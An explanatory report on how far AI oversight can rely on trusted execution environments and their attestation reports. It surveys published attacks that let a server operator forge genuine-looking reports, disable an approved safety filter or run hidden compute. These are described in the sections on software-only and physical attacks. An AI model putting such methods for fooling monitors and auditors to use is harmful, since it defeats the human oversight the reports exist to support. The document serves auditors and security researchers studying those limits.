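# How much trust AI oversight can place in trusted execution environments

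## What a trusted execution environment is and what its attestation proves

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-protected area in which code runs shielded from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. Intel, AMD, Arm and NVIDIA build the feature into server chips, and cloud companies such as Google and Microsoft rent out machines that have it, usually under the name "confidential computing". A TEE keeps code and data secret from whoever operates the server. It can also produce an attestation report, a signed statement of what software the processor started and on which version of the platform.

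Companies mostly buy the feature for its secrecy, so that they can process health or payroll records on somebody else's computers. Researchers who work on AI oversight care more about the signed attestation reports. An AI developer could give these to an auditor or regulator as evidence that limits on an AI agent (a system that takes actions itself, such as running code or sending messages) are in force, or that a data centre is doing only the computing its owner has declared. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out a common vocabulary for attestation. It distinguishes trust, which is a choice one party makes about a system, from trustworthiness, a quality of the system that may or may not justify that choice. The trustworthiness of the reports depends first on what the hardware guarantees when it works as designed.

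### How the hardware keeps the host out

On an ordinary cloud server, the hypervisor, the software that creates and manages virtual machines, can read and alter all of their memory. The host, the party that runs the server, controls the hypervisor and so can do the same. A TEE removes this power. The processor blocks other software from tampering with protected memory, and it encrypts data before sending it to the memory chips, which sit outside the processor on the motherboard.

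AMD's SEV-SNP, for example, protects whole virtual machines. It encrypts each machine's memory with a separate key. The key comes from a hardware random number generator and stays in registers that software cannot read. A hypervisor that reads the memory gets only encrypted bytes, as the white paper that introduced the design explains (AMD, 2020).

Encryption hides data but does not stop anyone from changing it. A hypervisor could save some encrypted bytes and put them back later, so that the virtual machine reads an out-of-date value without noticing. Freshness is the guarantee that memory returns the latest value written. AMD's processors enforce it against attacks by software with a table that records the owner of each 4-kilobyte page of memory, and they refuse any write that does not come from the page's owner. Intel's equivalent technology, TDX, relies more on cryptography. According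 to Intel, the processor stores a 28-bit authentication code with each small block of memory and shuts the virtual machine down if the block's contents do not match the code.

AMD's table restricts what software may write, but it does not stop someone with physical access from tampering with the memory itself. In Intel's design, an old block of memory still passes the check if its old authentication code is restored with it, and Intel states that TDX does not defend against this kind of physical replay.

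The hardware also protects data only while it is inside the environment. A virtual machine has to send and receive data through shared, unencrypted memory, so the software inside must encrypt its own network and disk traffic. A program that sends users' data to another server in readable form exposes that data even if nobody breaks the hardware.

### Enclaves, confidential virtual machines and GPUs

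TEEs differ in how much they enclose. An enclave, as in Intel's older SGX technology, protects a single program. Developers had to write software specially for it and fit that software into little memory. A confidential virtual machine, as in Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, protects a whole virtual machine with its own operating system, so existing software runs in it almost unchanged. But the operating system then adds to the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. An enclave's trusted computing base includes only the program and the platform beneath it. Intel also uses an SGX enclave to sign the attestation reports of TDX machines, so a weakness in SGX can become a weakness in TDX attestation.

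Large AI models run mainly on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory that the CPU's encryption does not cover. NVIDIA introduced confidential computing for GPUs with its Hopper generation (mainly the H100), and NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists the later Blackwell and Rubin generations as supporting it too. The GPU feature needs a confidential virtual machine on the CPU, which encrypts data and places it in a shared buffer. The GPU then copies the data from the buffer and decrypts it.

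Data in GPU memory is unencrypted because the GPU has to compute on it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) describes two protections that remain. A hardware firewall keeps the host from reading GPU memory, and that memory sits in the same package as the processor, where it is hard to probe without destroying the chip. The H100 server used in that work supported confidential mode for only one GPU at a time. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a newer system that also encrypts the links between GPUs, which matters because the largest models do not fit on one GPU.

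Outsiders have difficulty judging how well the GPU's protections work because most of the components that implement the confidential mode are closed, though NVIDIA has published some of the software. When Gu and colleagues scanned the H100's control registers from the position of a hostile host, the firewall hid nearly all of them, but 1,042 fields still returned values. NVIDIA does not publish what those fields do, so the researchers could not tell whether they were harmless.

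### Measurement and the certified key

Customers need evidence that a TEE's protection is switched on, and that evidence has to come from the chip. As Bursell points out in *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*, someone who asks for a TEE because they distrust the host can hardly accept the host's word that it has provided one.

It begins with the measurement, a cryptographic hash of the software loaded when the TEE starts. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes unpredictably if a single bit of the input changes. On AMD's chips a separate security processor builds the fingerprint page by page as the virtual machine loads. If D is the fingerprint so far and H is the hash function, then each new page updates it, with slight simplification, as follows:

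D (new) = H( D (old) ‖ page ‖ metadata )

The sign ‖ means "joined to", and the metadata include the page's type and memory address. Each step uses the previous result, so the final value depends on every page, its position and the order of loading.

The security processor then signs the report with its attestation key. An AMD chip derives this key from a secret fused into its silicon and the version numbers of four components: the security processor's boot loader, its operating system, the SEV-SNP firmware and the CPU's microcode. Each combination of chip and versions has its own key, and the derivation is one-way, so old firmware cannot compute the key for a newer version. AMD certifies the public half of the key. Anyone who copies the private half can forge reports with valid signatures.

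Tying keys to versions also lets the vendor recover from a security flaw. The vendor issues a patch, patched machines sign with a new key, and verifiers, the outside parties that check the reports, can tell which machines have installed the patch. Intel calls this process TCB (trusted computing base) recovery. It restores trust from that point on, but only for flaws that someone has found.

### Checking one report step by step

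Suppose that an auditor has approved a virtual machine image that contains a language model and a filter for dangerous requests. An operator claims to be running exactly this image on an AMD server. Powell (2022), in *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation*, lists the fields of the report and the question that a verifier should ask of each, and the check goes roughly like this:

1. The auditor works out in advance which measurement the approved image should produce, and sends the running virtual machine a fresh random number.
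2. The virtual machine creates a pair of cryptographic keys. It hashes the public key together with the random number and asks the security processor for a report that includes the result. The request travels through the hypervisor, but in encrypted form, so the host can block it but cannot rewrite it.
3. The auditor checks the signature and the certificate chain. AMD's root key must have certified an intermediate key, the intermediate key must have certified this chip's attestation key, and the attestation key must have signed the report. A break anywhere means that the report is altered or did not come from a genuine AMD chip.
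4. The auditor compares the measurement in the report with the expected one. If they differ, the host started something other than the approved image, or laid it out differently in memory.
5. The auditor reads the settings. Did the virtual machine start with debugging commands disabled? Can a helper program move it to another server, and if so, does that program have a valid report of its own?
6. The auditor checks the platform's version numbers against the vendor's list of known flaws.
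7. The auditor recomputes the hash from step 2. A match shows that the report is recent and that the public key belongs to this virtual machine, and the auditor can now use the key to open an encrypted connection that ends inside it.

Step 6 requires care because the report has four version fields. One gives the firmware version now running, another the version when the virtual machine started, and a third the version the host chooses to report, which may be lower than the real one so that updates do not disrupt customers. The verifier should rely on the fourth, the "committed" version, because the host can no longer roll the firmware back below it. A verifier who checked only the running version could approve a machine that the host could still roll back to vulnerable firmware.

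A system with a GPU needs a second report, for the GPU. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) describes a similar routine that uses a random number, a signature and a certificate chain. The verifier also asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of the certificates, then compares the GPU's measurements with reference values from NVIDIA. These values cover the GPU's firmware and configuration but do not identify the AI model. Evidence about the model has to come from the confidential virtual machine on the CPU, which can provide it only if whoever built the image arranged for the measurement to cover the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

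Many verifiers will not do all this themselves. NVIDIA runs an online service that checks GPU reports and returns a verdict. Birkholz and colleagues distinguish the verifier, which appraises the evidence, from the "relying party", which acts on the result. A regulator that relied on NVIDIA's service would be trusting the company as both the chip's maker and the verifier of its reports.

### What a valid report leaves open

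Even an attestation report that passes every check only identifies the software; it does not show that the software works correctly. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) defines a trusted computer as one that aims to guarantee that a correctly constructed program does what it is told. If the approved filter has a bug that lets every tenth dangerous request through, the measurement will still match. Somebody has to read the source code and confirm that it produces the binary with the measured hash. Outsiders can confirm this only if they can rebuild an identical binary, which few software projects allow.

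The measurement also describes the virtual machine only as it was at launch. An AMD virtual machine can request a new report at any time, but the report will contain the same measurement. An attacker who breaks into the operating system later can change how the program behaves without changing the measurement. A configuration file or command-line option that the measurement doesn't cover can do the same. Intel's TDX has additional registers that software can update with hashes of whatever it loads later. These help, but the code already inside the virtual machine updates them, so a verifier must trust that code to record the hashes accurately.

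None of the fields Powell lists gives the chip's location. The report includes a unique chip identifier, which an auditor could match against an inventory, but the chip would sign the same statement in an undeclared data centre as in a declared one. The fields also don't record whether someone has opened the server and attached a device to it. Researchers have shown that such physical attacks can succeed, and the signature on a report doesn't reveal them.

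An attestation report also leaves out everything running outside the machine it describes. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026), written during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls this the "gaping hole" in the plan. A host can start one confidential virtual machine with all the approved monitoring and a second one beside it with none. The first will produce valid reports and has no way to detect the second. Even a small hidden share of a data centre's chips may be enough to reach 10^24 operations, the strict threshold in a treaty that MIRI has proposed. If a data centre has 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10^15 operations a second, and its owner diverts 1% of them, those 100 chips together perform 10^17 operations a second and would reach the threshold in about 10^7 seconds, or between three and four months.

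### The vendors' threat models

Chip makers publish a threat model for each product, which lists the attackers and kinds of access the product is meant to withstand. All of these threat models treat the server's own software as potentially hostile. AMD treats the hypervisor, device drivers, other virtual machines and the BIOS (the motherboard firmware that starts the machine) as "fully untrusted" and possibly working together. For its earlier products, AMD assumed that the hypervisor might be buggy but was not malicious. Google reviewed version 1.5 of Intel's TDX and described a similar threat model, in which the host may be malicious or compromised down to the BIOS.

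On physical attacks the vendors promise much less, and not quite the same things.

| | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX | NVIDIA H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical attacks covered | Analysis of memory chips removed from the running system | The same, and also reading, altering or moving the contents of memory in use | "Basic" attacks, such as a device that taps the link between CPU and GPU |
| Physical attacks excluded | Tampering with the memory connection while the virtual machine runs | Replay of old memory contents | "Sophisticated" attacks |
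| Refusal of service by the host | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

AMD says it excludes these attacks because they are very complex and need a great deal of local access and resources. It cited the exclusion again in a later advisory, *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, when it declined to fix a flaw that researchers had reported. Kodalapura, writing for Intel, says the physical protection in TDX covers "simple" attacks such as probing the memory or swapping modules. A verifier can't tell from words like "simple", "basic" and "sophisticated" exactly which attacks are covered.

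NVIDIA's position on physical attacks seems to have changed. Nertney's 2023 white paper set the goal of preventing interposers, devices placed on a connection to observe or alter the traffic, from leaking data from either the GPU's link or the server's main memory. NVIDIA could not secure the main memory by itself, because the CPU protects it. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, part of a deployment guide last updated in June 2026, lists physical attack, without qualification, among the things the technology does not protect against. The same list includes malicious virtual machine images, vulnerable code inside them and side channels, which are indirect clues such as timing or patterns of memory use. AMD also says its hardware does not specifically prevent many side channels.

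Summaries for a wider audience often omit these limits. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* repeats a claim by Vaultody, a company that stores digital assets, that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access", though none of the three chip makers promises that.

Every threat model also assumes that the vendor is trustworthy. Whoever controls the vendor's certification keys could approve an attestation key that belongs to no real chip, then use it to sign reports about software that never ran. Nertney writes that NVIDIA destroys all other copies of each GPU's private key during manufacture, but outsiders cannot confirm this.

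### From protecting a customer to checking an operator

The two proposed uses of TEEs in AI oversight differ in what has to be proved. To enforce limits on an agent, the operator would run the agent, or at least the software that approves its actions, inside a TEE, and the attestation report would show that the approved controls had started. To verify computing, a company would declare what its chips are doing, for example that they only run certain finished models and train no new ones. An auditor would then have to establish that the declarations are accurate, that the declared work follows the rules, and that no work has been left out. Attestation can contribute directly to the first two of these checks. The third depends on the machines and virtual machines that send no report, so it needs other evidence, such as records of power use and network traffic.

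With a trusted execution environment, an auditor could confirm that every request passes through a safety filter without reading anyone's conversations, and a company could prove compliance without handing over its model. Cryptographic proofs can also show that a given model produced a given output, but Gloria Z notes that they slow the model down by several orders of magnitude. Confidential virtual machines are already on the market, and AI companies have commercial reasons to improve them.

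But the vendors designed these products for cloud customers. Although such a customer distrusts the host completely on paper, it has usually picked a large company with guarded buildings, a reputation to protect and little interest in any one client's data. Its main worries are a rogue employee or a hacker, so leaving physical attacks out of scope is reasonable in that setting. When an auditor checks an AI developer, the developer may own the building, the server and the chip. It can work on the hardware for months before the first inspection, with no one else's locks or cameras to stop it. A large operator already has the access and resources that AMD considered a high bar.

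A customer can withhold something the virtual machine needs until its report passes, which an auditor may not be able to do. In AMD's scheme, the customer sends the virtual machine its secrets only after the report passes. In NVIDIA's guide, a separate authority releases the key to a model's weights on the same condition, so the encrypted model is unusable without a valid report. An overseer could copy this arrangement by holding something an agent needs, such as a decryption key or a payment credential. But if the operator already has the weights and can run another copy outside the TEE, a missing report is only a warning. Vendors also decline to guarantee availability, which has different consequences for customers and overseers. If the host will not start the virtual machine, a customer has an outage, while an overseer can no longer observe the system it was meant to monitor.

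An auditor mainly wants to know which software is running, but data leaks matter for this too, because the attestation key is itself a secret inside the machine. A host that extracts the key can report the approved software while running something else. A flaw that exposes secrets may therefore be serious for oversight even when no user's data is at stake.

Attestation also requires trusting the vendor that certifies the keys. A business that already buys Intel's processors takes on little extra risk by also trusting Intel's signature. Two rival governments checking each other's compliance with a treaty would have to consider whether one of them could pressure the vendor. Gloria Z thinks it would probably be unacceptable in that setting to rely only on vendors based in a single country. AMD, Intel and NVIDIA are all headquartered in Santa Clara, California.

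## Laboratory attacks that need only control of the server's software

AMD and Intel treat the host's own software as potentially hostile, so an attack that uses only that software breaks their security guarantee. They cannot dismiss it as out of scope, as they do most physical attacks. Researchers have broken the guarantee several times in experiments where they had administrator control of a server's hypervisor and sometimes of its BIOS. An AI company that runs its own servers has the same control.

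### Foreshadow, microcode signatures and Heckler

The best-known early attack was Foreshadow, which Van Bulck and colleagues published against Intel's SGX in August 2018. It read enclaves' data out of the processor's cache, the small, fast memory beside each core. It exploited speculative execution, in which a processor begins work before it has finished checking whether the work is allowed. The attacker needed only to run software on the same machine. The team extracted the attestation key of Intel's own signing enclave, among other secrets, and could use it to sign reports about enclaves that did not exist. SGX reports at the time hid which machine had signed them, to protect users' privacy, so one stolen key cast doubt on reports from every machine. Intel released microcode that clears the cache when the processor leaves an enclave, then used TCB recovery to give patched machines new attestation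 keys.

A verifier has to trust the processor's microcode, a layer of low-level instructions that the vendor can update after sale. An AMD chip should accept only updates that AMD has signed, but researchers at Google found that the signature check relied on an unsuitable hash function. Someone with administrator control of the host could therefore make the chip accept their own microcode. In a harmless demonstration, the researchers made the processor's random number instruction always return 4. An attacker could have used the flaw to undermine both the secrecy and the integrity of a confidential virtual machine. The companies disclosed it in February 2025 as CVE-2024-56161. AMD corrected the check with new microcode and firmware, and a customer can confirm from the attestation report that a machine has the fix.

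*Heckler* (Schlüter, Sridhara and colleagues, 2024) showed that a hypervisor could break both the confidentiality and the integrity of virtual machines on AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX by sending them malicious interrupts. Interrupts are signals that make a processor stop and run a special routine, and hypervisors normally pass them to virtual machines. The attack needed no secret key or altered microcode. The measurement is fixed at launch, so it would not reveal the attack.

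### The table that has to be right at boot

Most of the recent attacks on SEV-SNP target its table of page owners, which AMD calls the reverse map table. SEV-SNP's predecessor encrypted memory without such a table, and *RMPocalypse* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2025) illustrates the danger with a login program. The hypervisor swaps the page that checks the password for one that always returns "success". The virtual machine then lets anyone in, even though the hypervisor never decrypted anything. The table prevents this by tying each page to one address in one virtual machine.

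Each entry in the table takes 16 bytes and covers 4,096 bytes of memory, so the whole table takes up about 0.4% of the total, or 16 gigabytes on a server with 4 terabytes. That is far too much to hold inside the processor, so AMD keeps the table in ordinary memory, and the table's own entries mark the memory it occupies as off limits to the hypervisor.

This works well once the table is complete, but the table can't protect itself while the server is still setting up SEV-SNP. During setup, the security processor, which also signs attestation reports, has to fill in the table while other mechanisms keep the hypervisor away. If the hypervisor gets in during that time, the damage lasts, because the processor will go on enforcing whatever the table contains. *RMPocalypse* (2025), the website for the attack of the same name, explains that overwriting 8 bytes is enough to compromise the rest of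 the table.

#### RMPocalypse

AMD has published some of the security processor's source code, which describes two barriers that should stop the main processor cores from writing to the table during set-up. Schlüter and Shinde found in their experiments that one of them was apparently not active. An attacker who controlled the hypervisor could exploit this without changing the BIOS. The attack worked on Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5 chips, the three generations of AMD processors that supported SEV-SNP.

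With the table in their hands, the researchers switched on debug mode in a virtual machine whose attestation report had said that debugging was off. In debug mode the host can ask the security processor to decrypt the machine's memory or write new contents into it. Each attempt to switch it on had an even chance of working, and a failed attempt cost the attacker nothing. The chance of success within n attempts is therefore

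P(n) = 1 − (1/2)^n

which comes to 99.9% for ten attempts. Schlüter and Shinde measured at most 7.2 milliseconds for those ten. They also returned a virtual machine to an earlier state of its processor registers, put their own code into its operating system, and made a modified virtual machine present the attestation report of an unmodified one.

AMD described the flaw more narrowly than the researchers, who claim a full breach of both secrecy and integrity. In a statement relayed in the server maker MiTAC Computing's *Security Center*, AMD warned of a possible "loss of SEV-SNP guest memory integrity" and did not mention secrecy. The two accounts are compatible because the table protects integrity, so integrity fails first, and the attacker then uses that failure to turn on debug mode and read everything. AMD reproduced the problem before it released fixes.

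#### Fabricked

In April 2026 some of the same researchers disclosed a different way to corrupt the same table. In an AMD server chip, a network called the Infinity Fabric carries data between the cores, the memory and attached devices, and the BIOS configures part of its routing at boot. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde found in *FABRICKED* that the security processor did not check whether the BIOS had locked those settings afterwards. A malicious host could exploit this to keep the security processor's entries from reaching the table. SEV-SNP still reported that it had started successfully, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*.

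This attack needs control of the BIOS as well as the hypervisor, which is more than RMPocalypse requires but still within AMD's threat model. SEV-SNP doesn't verify the BIOS, so an auditor can't tell from the attestation report whether the operator has altered the BIOS.

Schlüter and colleagues say that forging an attestation report worked every time. They ran the debug-mode attack 1,006 times and needed 1.97 attempts on average, close to the two expected if each attempt has an even chance of success. The attack took 1.59 milliseconds on average, including retries. The virtual machine under attack could not detect failed attempts, so the researchers could retry until one worked.

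#### Mior

Mior, which a team at ETH Zurich made public in November 2026, also corrupts the table during set-up. *Mior* (2026) describes redirecting the security processor's reads and writes to a device that the attacker controls, so that the processor's start-up checks pass while critical protections remain uninitialised. The attacker needs control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, plus an attached device such as a graphics card, which is ordinary equipment in an AI data centre.

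The team used Mior to read and write the memory of a confidential virtual machine that had debugging disabled. This succeeded in all 1,000 attempts on one Zen 5 chip, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). In a separate test, the researchers gave a malicious virtual machine the measurement of a harmless one, and the malicious machine's attestation reports then described the harmless software. The 1,000 attempts did not test this forgery, so its success rate can't be inferred from them.

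Both tests succeeded with "ciphertext hiding" turned on. This optional feature stops the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted form of a virtual machine's memory, which helps against several attacks that leak data, but it does not protect the table. The team also says that Mior is unrelated to Fabricked and its fix, so a server owner who had installed that fix could not assume that it also stopped Mior.

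#### A recurring weakness

Fabricked and Mior are what the researchers call interconnect corruption attacks. *Staleus* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) describes another, which needs only control of the hypervisor. It makes the security processor and the main cores read different versions of the same memory, which lets the host falsify the security processor's records of a virtual machine. The researchers report that the attack succeeded 100% of the time on one Zen 4 and one Zen 5 chip, and gave them full power to read and change a virtual machine that had already passed attestation. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* acknowledges the report and, as with RMPocalypse, describes the possible harm as a loss of integrity. AMD (2026) also lists a separate vulnerability, in which faulty access control in the firmware could have allowed a malicious hypervisor to bypass the table's protections.

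These flaws have different causes, and each needed its own fix, but they all seem related to how the security processor uses memory. The processor is a separate small computer, but it stores its most important records in the server's main memory and reaches them through routing and caching hardware that the host helps configure. AMD therefore has to check every setting the host could use to interfere. A patch for one such setting gives a verifier little information about the others.

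### False reports with genuine signatures

In RMPocalypse, Fabricked and Mior, the security processor itself signed the false reports, so the researchers did not need to steal an attestation key. The processor keeps each virtual machine's measurement encrypted in ordinary memory and relies on the table to stop the hypervisor from replacing it. Once the table has failed, the host can start one image and get the processor to sign a report containing the measurement of another.

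In the earlier example, the auditor has approved an image with a filter for dangerous requests. The operator now starts a copy without the filter, and the auditor receives a report with the approved measurement, a valid signature and a certificate chain that leads to AMD. The report also contains the auditor's own random number, because the modified virtual machine requested the report in the normal way. All of these checks pass. Only the check of the platform's version numbers might fail, and only if AMD already knows about the flaw and has issued a fix that changes the version. AMD did so for Fabricked, and its *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists, for affected processor families, the minimum version that a report from a patched machine should show.

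A stolen key, like the one in Foreshadow, is worse in one respect, because its holder can sign reports on any computer without running a TEE. The start-up attacks produce false reports only on the server under attack, and those reports still carry that chip's real identifier. This would limit the harm from one rogue administrator in a large cloud, but it helps less when a single company operates every server that the auditor wants to check.

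The debug-mode attacks create a different problem for the auditor, because the report may be accurate when it arrives. The operator starts the approved image, passes the check, and then turns on debug mode, which lets it read users' conversations or rewrite the filter in memory. Schlüter and Shinde point out that the virtual machine cannot detect this. An auditor who treats a successful check at launch as evidence about the following month is relying on the table staying intact throughout.

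### Leaked data compared with forged reports

Skyfall became public in the same week as Mior and also targets SEV-SNP, but it only reads data that the processor has left in its cache. It does not let the host change a virtual machine or falsify its attestation report. The team, from ETH Zurich and Google, built on Transient Scheduler Attacks, a group of AMD flaws made public in July 2025, and found gaps in the existing defences. *SKYFALL* lists three kinds of protected data that an attacker with control of the host's privileged software could recover: the saved state of a confidential virtual machine, decrypted microcode updates, and memory belonging to System Management Mode, a processor mode that firmware uses.

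In the most practical demonstration, the researchers recovered a disk-encryption key from a test virtual machine whose operating system they had changed to pause while the key was in the processor's registers. A real victim's system would not have this added pause. The team says an attacker could reach the same moment by using a known technique for stepping through a virtual machine, The Hacker News reports. Still, the published test is weaker evidence than a test against an unmodified system.

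*Heracles* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2025) extracted cryptographic keys and user passwords from SEV-SNP machines by exploiting the hypervisor's ability to have memory re-encrypted. Other researchers have gathered indirect clues instead. According to AMD's *TDXRay* bulletin, the TDXRay project traces which parts of memory an Intel TDX machine uses and when. AMD's *SNPeek* bulletin responds to researchers who built a toolkit for measuring such leaks. It describes the techniques as already documented and out of scope, but points to Zen 5 features that address some of them.

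For an auditor, loss of integrity is more serious than loss of confidentiality. If the host can read a conversation that passes through an approved filter, the users have lost their privacy, but the filter still works and the report that says so is still true. If the host can alter the filter or forge the report, the auditor no longer knows whether there is a filter. RMPocalypse, Fabricked, Staleus and Mior all cause loss of integrity. A hospital that keeps patient records in a confidential virtual machine has different priorities and would probably rank Skyfall and Heracles among the most alarming results.

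The exceptions are leaks of secrets that the verification itself depends on, such as the attestation key that Foreshadow read. Foreshadow could reach that key because Intel's signing enclave runs on the main processor cores. AMD's attestation key sits in the separate security processor, and the data that the Skyfall team recovered did not include it.

A host that obtained the private key behind the auditor's encrypted connection to the virtual machine could also impersonate the machine for as long as the auditor continued to accept that key. If an overseer has released a model's decryption key to an approved machine, a host that extracts the key can run the model elsewhere, without a filter or another valid report. Skyfall recovered a disk-encryption key, which is the same type of secret.

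Vendors' severity scores don't reflect these priorities very well. AMD gave the Fabricked flaw 5.9 out of 10, or medium, on the industry's standard scale. It rated the impact on the virtual machine's integrity as high and the impact on its confidentiality as none, even though the researchers used the flaw to read memory. The scale also gives a lower score when an attacker needs administrator privileges, which is sensible for a company worried about intruders. But an operator under inspection already has those privileges, so a verifier should not assume that a medium score means the flaw can wait.

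### How far the experiments reach

The researchers tested few machines, and the attacks differ in how much control they require.

| Attack | Processors tested | Control needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMPocalypse | One each of Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5 | Hypervisor | Read and changed memory; forged reports |
| Staleus | One each of Zen 4 and Zen 5 | Hypervisor | Read and changed memory after attestation |
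| Fabricked | One Zen 5 | Hypervisor and BIOS | Read and changed memory; forged reports |
| Mior | One Zen 5 | Hypervisor, BIOS and an attached device | Read and changed memory; forged reports |
| Skyfall | AMD EPYC server processors | Hypervisor | Leaked saved registers and a disk key |

The Zen 5 chip in each of the first four rows is a 16-core EPYC 9135, and high success rates don't make up for testing only one Zen 5 model. If an attack succeeds 1,000 times out of 1,000, one can be fairly confident that it fails less than about 0.3% of the time on that machine under those conditions, but not that it would work on a different chip. The Fabricked researchers could not test Zen 3 or Zen 4 because they had no suitable motherboard. The Mior team could not change the BIOS on those generations either, and calls them potentially affected.

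AMD has provided some evidence that the problems extend further. Its Fabricked advisory refers to "some Zen 5-based products" but also lists firmware updates for the older EPYC 7003, 8004 and 9004 families. This suggests that AMD thought those families needed changes, although it doesn't show that the complete attack would have worked on them. AMD's own reproduction of RMPocalypse is stronger evidence, particularly because researchers at ETH Zurich produced most of the results in the table.

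The laboratory servers were also easier to attack than many commercial ones. For Fabricked, Schlüter and colleagues chose a motherboard that accepts custom firmware. Many manufacturers add a separate chip that permits only firmware they have signed, and cloud companies generally prevent customers from replacing the firmware. The team did not try its attack on a rented cloud server, partly for that reason and partly because a mistake could have left the machine unable to start. The experiments therefore do not show how often a rogue employee at a large cloud company would succeed with Fabricked or Mior. RMPocalypse and Staleus would have been more useful to such an employee because they did not require a modified BIOS.

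These obstacles matter much less if the suspect is the operator itself. Fabricked notes that a board's firmware protection works independently of SEV-SNP, and that large cloud providers often have motherboards made to their own designs. Such a provider could decide which firmware its servers accept. It could also restart a server at any time, which would help with an attack that has to take place during set-up.

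Researchers have published more about AMD than about Intel, partly because AMD discloses more. The Fabricked team wanted to examine both but soon gave up on Intel's TDX, because Intel does not document how its processors check the routing settings. AMD had published enough source code for the researchers to work with. An earlier Google review found no weakness in how TDX handles a malicious BIOS, but the reviewers also complained about missing specifications and source code. Staleus does not apply to TDX, whose design is not built on an equivalent of AMD's security processor. It is not known whether the routing attacks would work on TDX, and the absence of a published attack on Intel is weak evidence that none exists.

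## Laboratory attacks that need physical access to the server

Researchers who could open the server have broken both Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. Between September 2025 and September 2026, they published four attacks that use an interposer between the processor and a memory module. The cheapest cost about $50, and none cost more than about $1,000. Both vendors say such attacks are outside their threat models (Intel, *TEE.fail*, 2025; AMD, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). But a company that runs its own servers can open them whenever it likes, so its auditors have to consider these attacks.

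Lee, Jung and colleagues (2019), in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, monitored the connection between an SGX processor and its memory. The processor encrypted the data but not the memory addresses, so the team could see which parts of memory a program used and when. That was enough to recover confidential data from a spell checker and a widely used caching program. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2019 paper put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. The recent attacks are far cheaper, and they expose or alter the contents of memory.

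### What server processors gave up for larger memories

All four attacks exploit the way server processors encrypt memory. The encryption is deterministic, which means that the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext (the encrypted form). If K is the secret key, a the address and P the data, the ciphertext is

C = E( K, a, P )

Nothing in this formula changes with time. If a program stores "yes" at some address, then "no", then "yes" again, someone watching the connection sees one ciphertext, then a different one, then the first one again, and learns that the original value has returned. An observer who discovers what a ciphertext stands for can recognise it from then on. Intel describes this as building a dictionary that translates ciphertext into data, and the method works best for data with few possible values.

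Even carefully written cryptographic software is exposed. Programmers usually make it take the same time whatever the secret key is, so that nobody can work out the key by timing the software. This doesn't protect the key from an observer who can see values repeat in memory, as The Hacker News (2025) explains in its report on one of the attacks.

The other weakness is the lack of a freshness check. An old ciphertext still decrypts correctly, so the processor can't tell that it is out of date. For example, a program might record how much money an AI agent may still spend. If the balance falls from $100 to zero and the memory then returns the earlier ciphertext, the processor decrypts it, gets $100 and continues with that balance.

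A counter could fix both problems. If the processor increased a number n each time it wrote to an address, and included that number in the encryption, the formula would become

C = E( K, a, n, P )

Repeated data would then look different every time, and old data would fail a check against the current value of n. But a large memory needs too many counters to fit inside the processor, so most of them have to go into the same untrusted memory, where they also need protection. The usual solution is a tree in which each level protects the counters below it and only the top level stays inside the processor.

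Checking the tree takes time because, in the worst case, the processor has to fetch data from every level to check a single read. If each counter covers 64 bytes and each node covers eight nodes below it, 512 megabytes of memory need a tree of 8 levels and a terabyte needs 12. The counters also take up memory that customers could otherwise use.

Intel's older SGX chips for personal computers had stronger protection but supported only 512 megabytes of encrypted memory. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel moved to deterministic encryption on servers to support a terabyte, about 2,000 times as much. The paper on one of the other attacks gives the same reason for the missing freshness checks in both Intel's and AMD's designs. A virtual machine that loads a large AI model needs far more than 512 megabytes, so the change that made TEEs practical for AI also removed protections an auditor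 would want.

### Battering RAM and WireTap

A team from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham published Battering RAM on 30 September 2025. The attack affects Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP on servers with DDR4 memory, the generation before the DDR5 in current servers. Its interposer costs less than $50 and can both read and change the contents of memory. The Hacker News (2025) describes the likely attacker as a rogue cloud provider or an insider with limited physical access.

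The same team had published a related attack, BadRAM, in December 2024. Intel and AMD responded with software fixes that make their processors check at start-up that two different addresses do not lead to the same piece of memory. The Battering RAM interposer behaves normally during this check and interferes with memory only afterwards. As with the attacks on AMD's table of page owners, passing a check at start-up does not guarantee that memory remains secure later.

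On Intel's chips, the researchers could read and write an enclave's data unencrypted. On AMD's, they could undermine attestation and put a back door into a virtual machine. KU Leuven says that an attacker can do this without leaving any trace. SecurityWeek reports that the weakness is in the hardware design and that the researchers confirmed no software or firmware update can fix it.

WireTap, from researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, followed within days. *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* (Underhill, 2025) describes how it takes cryptographic keys from the memory traffic of DDR4 systems. The interposer reads the traffic without changing it. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the equipment cost less than $1,000 and that the attacker also had to control how the enclave ran.

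WireTap extracted an SGX attestation key, as Foreshadow had in 2018. Intel could respond to Foreshadow with new microcode and new keys, but WireTap exploits the encryption hardware, so the same attack could extract a replacement key.

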